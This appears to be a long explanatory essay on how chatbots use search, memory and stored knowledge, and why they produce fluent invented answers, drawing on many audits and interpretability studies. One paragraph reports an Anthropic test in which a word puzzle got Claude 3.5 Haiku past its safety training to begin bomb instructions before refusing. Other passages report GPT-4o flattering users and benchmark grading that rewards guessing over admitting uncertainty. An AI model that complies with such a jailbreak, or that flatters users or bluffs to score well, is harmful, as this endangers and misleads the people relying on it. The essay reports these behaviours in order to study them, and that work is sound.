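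A chatbot with web search doesn't always use it. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions in several languages, sent 380 requests to each of three models through the companies' programming interfaces. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched in 50.3 per cent of cases, Google's gemini-3.5-flash returned search data in 88.2 per cent, and Perplexity's Sonar, which always searches, did so in all of them. When gpt-5.4-mini didn't search, its answers averaged more than 1,300 characters and had no citations. The ChatGPT product cited 641 different websites in English, compared with 21 for gpt-5.4-mini, so the 50.3 per cent figure may not apply to it.

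ChatGPT's memory lets it retrieve information from a user's past conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how this feature has changed. From April 2024, ChatGPT saved notes during a conversation when it got a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that compiles potentially useful information from past chats. The 2026 version relies on this process and revises its entries as time passes, so after the trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

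In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what equipment they need for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a matching trigger. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's own tests was 82.8 per cent, up from 67.9 per cent in 2025, and ChatGPT followed users' preferences 71.3 per cent of the time, up from 55.3 per cent.

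Users can see only part of this process. ChatGPT may list the chats, files or emails that contributed to a personalised answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. The summary of what ChatGPT remembers is also incomplete. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so to remove a detail, a user has to delete the chat, the memory and any other source that contains it.

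### When a document contradicts the weights

Suppose a user pastes in a spoof news story announcing that Lyon is now the capital of France. The model's weights make "Paris" a likely answer, but the story raises the probability of "Lyon". The model has no separate step that compares the two and picks one. Boer and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who traced such conflicts through attention heads, MLPs and the stream. They found that stored and supplied information coexist and travel through largely different attention heads, and that whichever builds up the stronger signal over the layers determines the answer without erasing the other.

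This fits the additive picture of recall from the weights. In an invented example, recall adds 4 to the score of "Paris" and copying adds 6 to the score of "Lyon". If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "Lyon" is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or 88 per cent. If the story mentions Lyon only in passing and copying adds 3 instead, the probability falls to 27 per cent.

On this account, a document should override a weakly stored fact about a village more easily than a strongly stored one, such as the capital of France, and a plain statement should override a stored fact more easily than a hint. Training and instructions can also make the model rely more on the supplied text. But companies can't simply switch off the weights, because the model needs them to understand the document. The model ought to let a current web page override an outdated fact, but not a spoof.

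In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a model's answer doesn't follow the information supplied in tables or in graphs, which store facts as links between items. Software has to turn both into a single sequence of tokens before a model can process them. A table row might become "Leeds | manager | Priya Nair", and the model has to work out from the separators and headings which entries belong together.

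Even when the input contained everything needed, the models sometimes gave false answers. In these cases, Li and colleagues found that attention concentrated on structural cues that act as shortcuts, instead of spreading over the whole input. The MLPs also failed to build representations that reflected the supplied facts, so the models relied instead on what their weights stored. The MLP failures appeared consistently, while the attention pattern varied more with the task. This suggests that a model may copy the right words to the right position but still fail to turn them into a usable fact in later layers.

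The patterns also held for tables and for questions that required several links. They were regular enough for the researchers to detect false answers from the model's internal state. But they are associations, so they don't show that the MLP failure caused the false answers.

### Telling context from memory inside a model

If stored and supplied facts travel by different routes, a researcher should be able to tell from the activations which one produced an answer. Boer and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They needed examples in which they already knew where the answer came from, so they built a dataset called AttriWiki from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. The procedure for each example was:

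1. Choose a name in a passage, such as King Henry III in an article on the Battle of Evesham.
2. Test whether the model can produce the name without being given it. The tests were a short dialogue, a direct question and the passage cut off just before the name. If the model passes any of them, label the name "known".
3. If the name is known, remove every mention of it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it. If it is unknown, leave it in and remove a different name, so that the model has to copy it.
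4. Add the start of a sentence that leads to the name, let the model complete it and save the activations.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model. The researchers then trained a linear probe on a weighted average of the activations from all layers:

p = σ(w · Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ + b)

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at layer ℓ, α_ℓ is the learned weight of that layer, w and b are the probe's other learned numbers, and σ turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory. The most useful layers were in the upper middle of the network.

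Macro-F1 measures the probe's success by balancing missed cases against false alarms for each of the two labels and averaging the results. A perfect score is 1. The probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. It also reached accuracies of 0.94 to 0.999 on two existing sets of questions without further training. Classifiers that used only the words of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording contained some of the information needed to predict the labels, but far from all of it.

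AttriWiki's labels have a weakness: every recalled name is one the model knows and every copied name is one it doesn't, so the probe might be detecting familiarity instead of the source. The researchers therefore asked the models questions they could answer from memory and supplied passages that also contained the answers. The probe classified 87.1 per cent of these answers as coming from the passage, which a detector of familiarity would not do. Boer and colleagues conclude that models strongly prefer the supplied text when either source would be enough. But these cases have no independent labels against which to check the probe's classifications. The two sources also agreed, so the result doesn't show which one the models would follow if the sources conflicted.

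The probe did worse when the researchers put the right answer into an otherwise unrelated passage. It should have classified the answer as coming from memory, but its accuracy on Llama fell to 0.724. A more complex probe's accuracy fell to 0.541, close to guessing, apparently because it had learned to detect repeated names. Some of the classifications counted as errors may have been correct, since the name's presence in the passage could have helped the model produce it.

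Models made more errors when they relied on the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70 per cent when a model should have used its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30 per cent when it should have used the passage but relied on memory. Many answers were wrong even when the model used the right source.

The probe has several limits as a tool for everyday chatbots. It works on short factual answers, but less well when there is no clear name to examine. Each model needs its own probe, which may need retraining when the model changes. Running a probe also requires access to the model's activations, so only OpenAI could run one on ChatGPT.

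### What a citation shows

A link beside a sentence can point to a page that supports the claim or to the page the claim came from. Researchers call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution. A chatbot may recall from its weights that Paris is the capital of France and then link to an encyclopedia, which supports the claim but wasn't its source. It may also take a figure from a report, misstate it and link to the report, which doesn't support the claim.

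There is some direct evidence that models handle citing a source separately from using it. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss traced how a model with retrieval produces its citations. They found that the model can add a link without drawing on the linked passage, so a correct-looking link doesn't prove that the model used the page.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) compared the claims in chatbots' answers with the pages their searches had returned. Most supported claims were backed by a page the chatbot cited, but often not the one linked directly after the claim. Others were supported only by search results the chatbot never cited. Some claims had no support in any of the pages and may have come from the weights. A claim can be accurate even if the link after it doesn't support it. In ChatGPT, claims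 supported only by uncited results had an average factual accuracy score of 3.33, almost as high as the 3.47 for claims supported by the attached citation.

This comparison can't establish where a claim came from, since a model could have recalled a fact that also appears on a page it retrieved. The list of links isn't a full record of what the chatbot retrieved. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites a 2025 audit by Strauss and colleagues that distinguished the pages chatbots apparently visited from those they cited.

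### Errors in current products

The best-known test of sourcing is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, they judged 2,709 answers, all from free or consumer versions of the chatbots.

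The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of answers. DW, one of the broadcasters, reported that 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems and 20 per cent had major factual errors. Gemini had significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists failures such as invented links, false claims about whether a source is available and crediting the wrong outlet for a syndicated story.

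The 45 per cent figure covers errors, missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it doesn't mean that nearly half the answers were false. The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC study, though the EBU and BBC say the results from all the publishers can't be compared directly with that study. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that in January 2026 a Polish research body presented a replication with similar results.

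The EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10 per cent of people in a large international survey used chatbots for news. The closest thing to a successor study, by other researchers, is *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). It tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 with 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reporting in six regional services. The best systems answered more than 90 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent when they had to write the answer themselves.

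How often a chatbot included links was a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8 per cent of its answers and was right 85.0 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro included one in 84.7 per cent and was right 93.7 per cent of the time. Across the six chatbots, the rank correlation between including links and accuracy was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few systems. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so the scores may be out of date.

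Chatbots answered 79 per cent of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other regions, and the links in their answers suggest that retrieval was part of the cause. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* gives an example about India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article the question was based on put it at 7 per cent, but one chatbot answered 10 per cent after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 per cent. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. The researchers attributed this difference to scraping and licensing rules, which affect the sites a chatbot can use.

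In another test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The study's 90 per cent failure rate on elections combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, so it is hard to compare with other results.

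Other studies check individual statements against the pages they cite. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 result by Wu and colleagues, who found that about 30 per cent of statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in their sources. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, on medical questions. An automated checker found support for 47.1 per cent of the 12,175 cited statements it could assess. Because it was stricter than human reviewers, the researchers adjusted the estimate to 56.7 per cent, with a range of 45.3 to 68.6 per cent. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Statements that lack support in their cited sources may still be true.

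## How the words are chosen and why invented answers come out fluent

The software turns the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token, into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / sum of exp(zⱼ / T) over all tokens j

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours the top scores. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives 5 to "Canberra", 3 to "Sydney" and 1 to "Melbourne". If all other tokens have negligible probability, the result depends on the temperature as follows:

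| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

At temperature 1, a lead of two points makes "Canberra" about 7.4 times (e²) as likely as "Sydney". At temperature 2, the same lead makes it only 2.7 times as likely. At temperatures close to zero, the software almost always picks "Canberra". Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so lowering it makes a model's answers more consistent without adding any information. If "Sydney" had the top score, lowering the temperature would make the wrong answer more common.

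Developers can also exclude unlikely candidates. A setting called top-k keeps only the k highest-scoring tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, "Melbourne" drops out, and the other two share its 2 per cent. Some models no longer offer these controls. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic tells developers to leave out all three settings when they use Claude Fable 5.2.

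### Different answers to the same question

With the invented scores above and a temperature of 1, a user who asked about Australia 100 times would get a wrong city about 13 times. Real models do much better on easy questions, but their answers still vary. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4 per cent. Being right every time is a stricter standard than ordinary accuracy, because a model that is right 99 per cent of the time has only about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving 100 right answers in a row, if each attempt is independent.

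Answers vary far more when the model has no stored fact that favours one of them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", but his birthday is in autumn.

A chatbot can give a made-up date even when "I don't know" is its most likely single reply. Suppose each possible reply is one token, and the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10 per cent and spreads the other 90 per cent evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets about 0.25 per cent, so "I don't know" is 40 times as likely as any one date. But the software still picks a date nine times out of ten. The user sees only that date, with no sign that the other 364 were equally likely.

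The same example shows why an invented answer reads as well as a true one. Training text contains many sentences that give someone's birthday, so the model can predict the phrasing, and that a date comes next, with near certainty, without favouring any particular date. Researchers call a fluent statement a hallucination if it is false or unsupported by the sources given.

One early word can also influence the rest of a reply. If the software happens to pick "Sydney" as Australia's capital, a sentence about Sydney's harbour then fits better than one about Canberra's parliament, so the wrong answer may include accurate details about the wrong city. In a plain answer, the software doesn't go back and delete a token, although the model can write a correction later.

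Anthropic's researchers saw Claude 3.5 Haiku do this when they tested it with a word puzzle designed to get round its safety training. The puzzle led Claude to spell out "BOMB" and start giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. Once it had begun listing ingredients, it was very likely to continue to the end of the clause or sentence. It then wrote "However" and refused. Features that respond to the start of a new sentence helped produce the "However", so it seems Claude could change direction more easily after a full stop than mid-sentence.

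### What post-training changes

Without any chat formatting, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and a definition of the game. Claude had no information about Batkin, but a sentence like this nearly always continues with a sport, so the model supplied one. When a user asked the same question in a chat, Claude apologised and replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of him. Post-training had made it much more likely to reply this way when it lacked information.

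Post-training also changes the tone. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts the weights towards replies that people rate highly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this method among the sources of hallucination, because raters prefer replies that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company explained that it had relied too much on immediate ratings such as a thumbs-up.

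A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that the model gave its answer a high probability. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" reads the same whether "Sydney" had a probability of 12 or 90 per cent. Post-training can also distort the probabilities. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, but less closely afterwards.

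### When a name looks familiar

The Anthropic researchers who traced the Dallas example also looked for the part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that determines whether it answers or declines. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, while features for people and topics the model has information about suppress it.

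When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the known-name features are active because the name is familiar, the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive, and Claude replies "Basketball". When the name is Michael Batkin, which is unfamiliar, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, and Claude apologises.

The researchers then changed these features directly. When they activated the known-name features in the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the known-answer features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes replied with words that suggested uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical".

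A partly familiar name can switch off Claude's default of declining to answer even when Claude doesn't know the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude said it couldn't name a paper with confidence. For Karpathy, some of the known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

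So recognising a person and recalling a fact about them appear to be partly separate in Claude. Claude associates Karpathy's name with deep learning, which is enough to make a famous deep learning paper a plausible guess, but nothing in this circuit checks whether the particular fact is stored.

The experiments support this account but don't show that it is complete. The researchers often had to push features much further than they go in a normal run. Activating the unfamiliar-name features also didn't make Claude refuse the question about Michael Jordan, although the simple version of the account predicts that it would.

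A separate 2025 study by Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which are helper networks that express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features marked names the model recognised, and others marked unfamiliar names. Changing these features could make the model refuse questions about well-known people or invent details about unknown ones.

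The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the features controlled refusals in the chat version too. This suggests that post-training reused a distinction between known and unknown names that pretraining had created. The features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry a subject's attributes to the final position, so they may affect recall as well as the decision to answer.

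Ferrando and colleagues tested only English. A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, extends the work to Arabic. In Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the features still worked even though the answer was false. The mechanism apparently responds to whether the model has an answer, true or false.

### Late signals to abstain

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They looked at the logits just before the first word of the reply and calculated:

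Δ is the highest logit of any token that starts an answer minus the highest logit of any token that starts an admission such as "I don't know".

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the models went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases, so the first token is a good guide to whether a model will answer.

The questions came from three sets. One has questions with no definitive answer, another supplies a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and the third leaves out a document that the reasoning needs. On average, Δ was zero or higher for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for a Qwen model to 41 per cent for a Gemma model. In one such case, Δ was 3.25, which by the softmax formula means the best answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as likely as the best abstaining one.

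The researchers split Δ into contributions from each head and MLP. To find out which of these components mattered for the decision to answer or abstain, they attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates. A median of 5.2 per cent of components mattered. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse answering's lead.

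This differs from the account of Claude, in which refusal is the default and recognizing a name removes it. The two studies used different models and kinds of question, one involving a missing document and the other an unfamiliar name, which have little in common. Invented answers may well have several internal causes.

The models also contained more information about the gaps in their knowledge than they used. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of the components they had found. Its decisions about when to answer were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than Δ's, and it cut unnecessary refusals by a factor of 2.5. Amplifying the abstaining components, even to 1,000 times their normal strength, barely reduced the number of questions that the models answered but should have declined.

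### Why a base model must make some errors

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to some invented answers even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their clearest case is arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the data can predict. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name or job.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays. Most are about famous people, but 200 are about people whose birthdays appear only once. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. By this estimate, about 20 per cent of further questions from the same source will concern someone whose birthday is not in the training text. If the model has learned to imitate text that gives a date, it will give one for these people too, and that date will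 nearly always be wrong.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that are facts seen once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. With birthdays, E is 364. If N is a billion and s is 20 per cent, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so the model must be wrong at least 19 per cent of the time, minus δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 percentage points, which makes the guaranteed minimum error rate much lower.

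A model could avoid the limit by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate its training text poorly, and δ would be large. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but their version didn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

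The newer paper also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. It compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of judging whether an answer is valid. The model judges a set of statements, half of them true and half randomly chosen falsehoods, and counts as accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Its error rate when it writes is roughly at least twice its error rate as a judge. If it misjudges 10 per cent of the statements, at least 20 per cent of what it writes will be wrong, less a small correction and δ.

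A model may judge badly because it represents the problem poorly. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The model may receive the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D. False statements in the training text also cause errors, as do problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time.

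### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because companies want their models to do well on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, compared with zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this grading. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained invented information.

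They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the instructions. The test sets a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score for three levels of confidence:

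| Chance of being right | t = 0, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

With no penalty, a model should answer every time. At t = 0.9, it should answer only in the last row. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but by its own formula the penalty should be 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want to add such targets to the main tests that companies already compete on. A separate hallucination test would have little effect if models that guess still score higher on all the others.

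### Objections

Kalai and colleagues accept that the statistical limit applies to base models, while people use models that have been through post-training. They point out that a program could avoid hallucinating entirely if it answered only from a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Xu and colleagues, however, in a 2024 proof described in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, concluded that no language model can be right about every possible input. The two results are compatible if declining to answer doesn't count as an error, but a chatbot that declined nearly everything would be useless.

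Real facts are also less arbitrary than those in the proof. A person's name may hint at their birthplace, and a company's name at its industry, so a model can do better than chance on facts it has never seen. The limit is most convincing for details such as dates and identification numbers. The proof also assumes that each fact has only one wording, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact has several.

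The argument about grading is harder to test. It shows that guessing is the best strategy on most exams, but companies don't have to train their models with the exams' scoring rule. The mechanisms in Claude and in the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied also suggest that a model can answer because it misjudges what it knows, even when it would do better to decline. Better scoring would give companies a reason to fix such failures but wouldn't correct them directly.

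Training a model to obey a confidence target has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cites an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues in which models did not learn to behave differently for different targets. It proposes a method intended to let a model decide directly from the stated target whether to answer.

More encouragingly, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a model with only 4 billion parameters could tell its right answers from its wrong ones as well as much larger models could. Knowing fewer facts may make this easier. A model with no Māori text in its training data can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to judge whether it can answer each question.

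Search reduces the need to guess, but under right-or-wrong grading, a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing useful. Search also doesn't help with mistakes such as miscounting the letters in a word.

### Recognising a fact without producing it

A model can fail to produce a fact and still recognise it, as Gemma did with the Volvo B58. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied how training creates this difference. It compared generation ("What is the capital of France?") with verification ("Is Paris the capital of France?").

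The two scores need careful interpretation, because a model that always answers "yes" can appear to know the answers. If users propose a wrong answer only 10 per cent of the time, a model that agrees with everyone is right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore asked about right and wrong answers in equal numbers, so that guessing would score 50 per cent.

Researchers trained eight open models from four families on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text stated each fact in ten ways and contained no questions about them. In every model, verification improved before generation did. For part of the training, a model could judge answers well above chance but produced almost none of them itself. Most models eventually learned to do both, although the smallest Phi model never fully caught up. The training loss did not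 show when the gap between verification and generation opened or closed.

When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to generate the earlier facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A chatbot may therefore be unable to recall a fact it once produced but still recognise it when a user suggests it.

To update a fact, the researchers replaced the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences. The models soon produced only the new answer, but when asked about the old one, they still confirmed it as correct. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It makes sense because no training sentence said that the old answer had become false. News reports often have the same gap. An article about a new chief executive may never state that the previous one no longer has the job.

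The researchers looked for the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with questions about 2002 to 2024. The questions were about S&P 500 closing prices, which receive a lot of coverage; NBA scores, which receive less; and winning lottery numbers, which receive very little. For older or less publicised events, the models could often neither produce nor verify the answer. As coverage grew, they could first verify it and later also produce it. They did not become reliable at both for the lottery numbers in any year.

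This evidence is weaker than the training experiments because the researchers couldn't see how often each fact appeared in the training data. A model with only a rough idea of the stock market's level in a given year might also reject some wrong prices without having stored the right one. But the results fit the controlled tests, and they suggest that a model would reject some of its own invented answers if it had to check them. Such checks would still miss some errors, since a model in the multi-verse state would also approve an outdated answer.

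### Invented links in a chain of reasoning

A model can also give a false answer by combining familiar facts wrongly. In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat reasoning as finding a path through a network of linked items. If a text says that John knows Kim and Kim knows Scott, the path from John to Scott goes through Kim. A model trained on many direct links between John and Scott may write that link instead, even though the text doesn't contain it.

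To study this, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on artificial networks of linked items. In the first experiment, which used a network of ten items, each prompt listed some of the links and asked for a path using only those. Early in training, the model included links that existed in the full network but not in the prompt, and it only later learned to avoid them. When the researchers used just 0.1 per cent of the available examples, the model never learned this properly, even though its loss continued to fall. They call this failure path reuse, because the model reuses a memorised route where the prompt requires a different one.

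They found the opposite problem in models trained for a long time to produce paths from memory, with no list of links in the prompt. Accuracy eventually fell because the models began to skip steps. For example, a route from David to John to Kim would become a direct link from David to Kim. The false links often led to items with many connections. Dai and colleagues call this path compression.

Path reuse resembles what happens when a model ignores a pasted document and answers from its weights, and path compression resembles the shortcuts in two-hop questions. But a network of ten items is far smaller than the store of knowledge in ChatGPT, and the researchers controlled the amount and order of training in ways that no commercial developer does. The experiments show that ordinary next-token training can produce both errors, but not how many of a chatbot's mistakes come from either one.

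### Error rates in late 2026

The most useful independent figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test by Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. The test is designed to measure what models can recall from their weights, so it doesn't cover search. Models gain a point for a right answer and lose a point for a wrong one, with no change for declining to answer. This matches the target t = 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. Scores run from −100 to 100.

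In November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero on the AA-Omniscience test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

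hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11 per cent, which means that when it failed to give a right answer, it gave a wrong one 11 per cent of the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part. The rate is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower rate of 4 per cent, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate.

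The published figures are enough to work out roughly how often two of the leading models were right and wrong. The last three columns show what they would score with different penalties for a wrong answer:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | about −130 |

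Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model in the test, but it also got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. Carbon gave fewer correct answers and declined far more often. Fable would come first on an ordinary exam, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues describe. The last column is only an illustration, since both models might have declined more questions if the instructions had stated a penalty of 9.

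These questions are deliberately difficult, so users should not expect a 22 per cent error rate in everyday use. The ranking may also have changed, since TecAdmin lists a new Claude Fable and a new GPT-6 flagship among the models released that November.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering replies. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its replies to a set of health questions were 12 per cent shorter, and its score on them fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart, without exact figures, and Infobae doesn't say whether the model could use web search in those tests.

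## Why the network's internal workings are hard to read

An error rate doesn't explain why a model got a particular question wrong. The reason is hard to find even with an open-weight model, where a researcher can record everything the network does. According to Anthropic's summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper, researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly. They can record every neuron at the same time, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, but they can't explain why the arithmetic leads to the behaviour they see.

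A neuron here is one entry in the long list of numbers inside an MLP, or one coefficient in the key-value picture. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. When it processes the seven tokens of "What is the capital of France?", it computes about 2.2 million neuron values before it writes anything. A printout of these values, the attention shares and the weights would completely and accurately record how the model chose its first word, but nobody could learn the reason for the choice by reading it.

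### Secrecy and opacity

OpenAI keeps some information about ChatGPT secret, though it could publish it tomorrow. ChatGPT is also opaque, meaning that even people who had all the numbers in its network couldn't yet interpret most of them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is opaque too, even though anyone can download it. By contrast, a bank's secret formula for credit scores might be easy to understand if it only adds up points for income and missed payments.

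Anthropic's researchers have full access to Claude, but most of their attribution graphs did not give them satisfying insight. If OpenAI released ChatGPT's weights, many more people could study the model, but they would start with the same difficulty.

### Nobody designed the mechanism

Training adjusts billions of weights to improve the model's predictions, but the weights have no labels. In contrast, a programmer who writes software to look up capitals chooses each step and usually gives it a name, such as "find_capital", so another programmer can follow the code.

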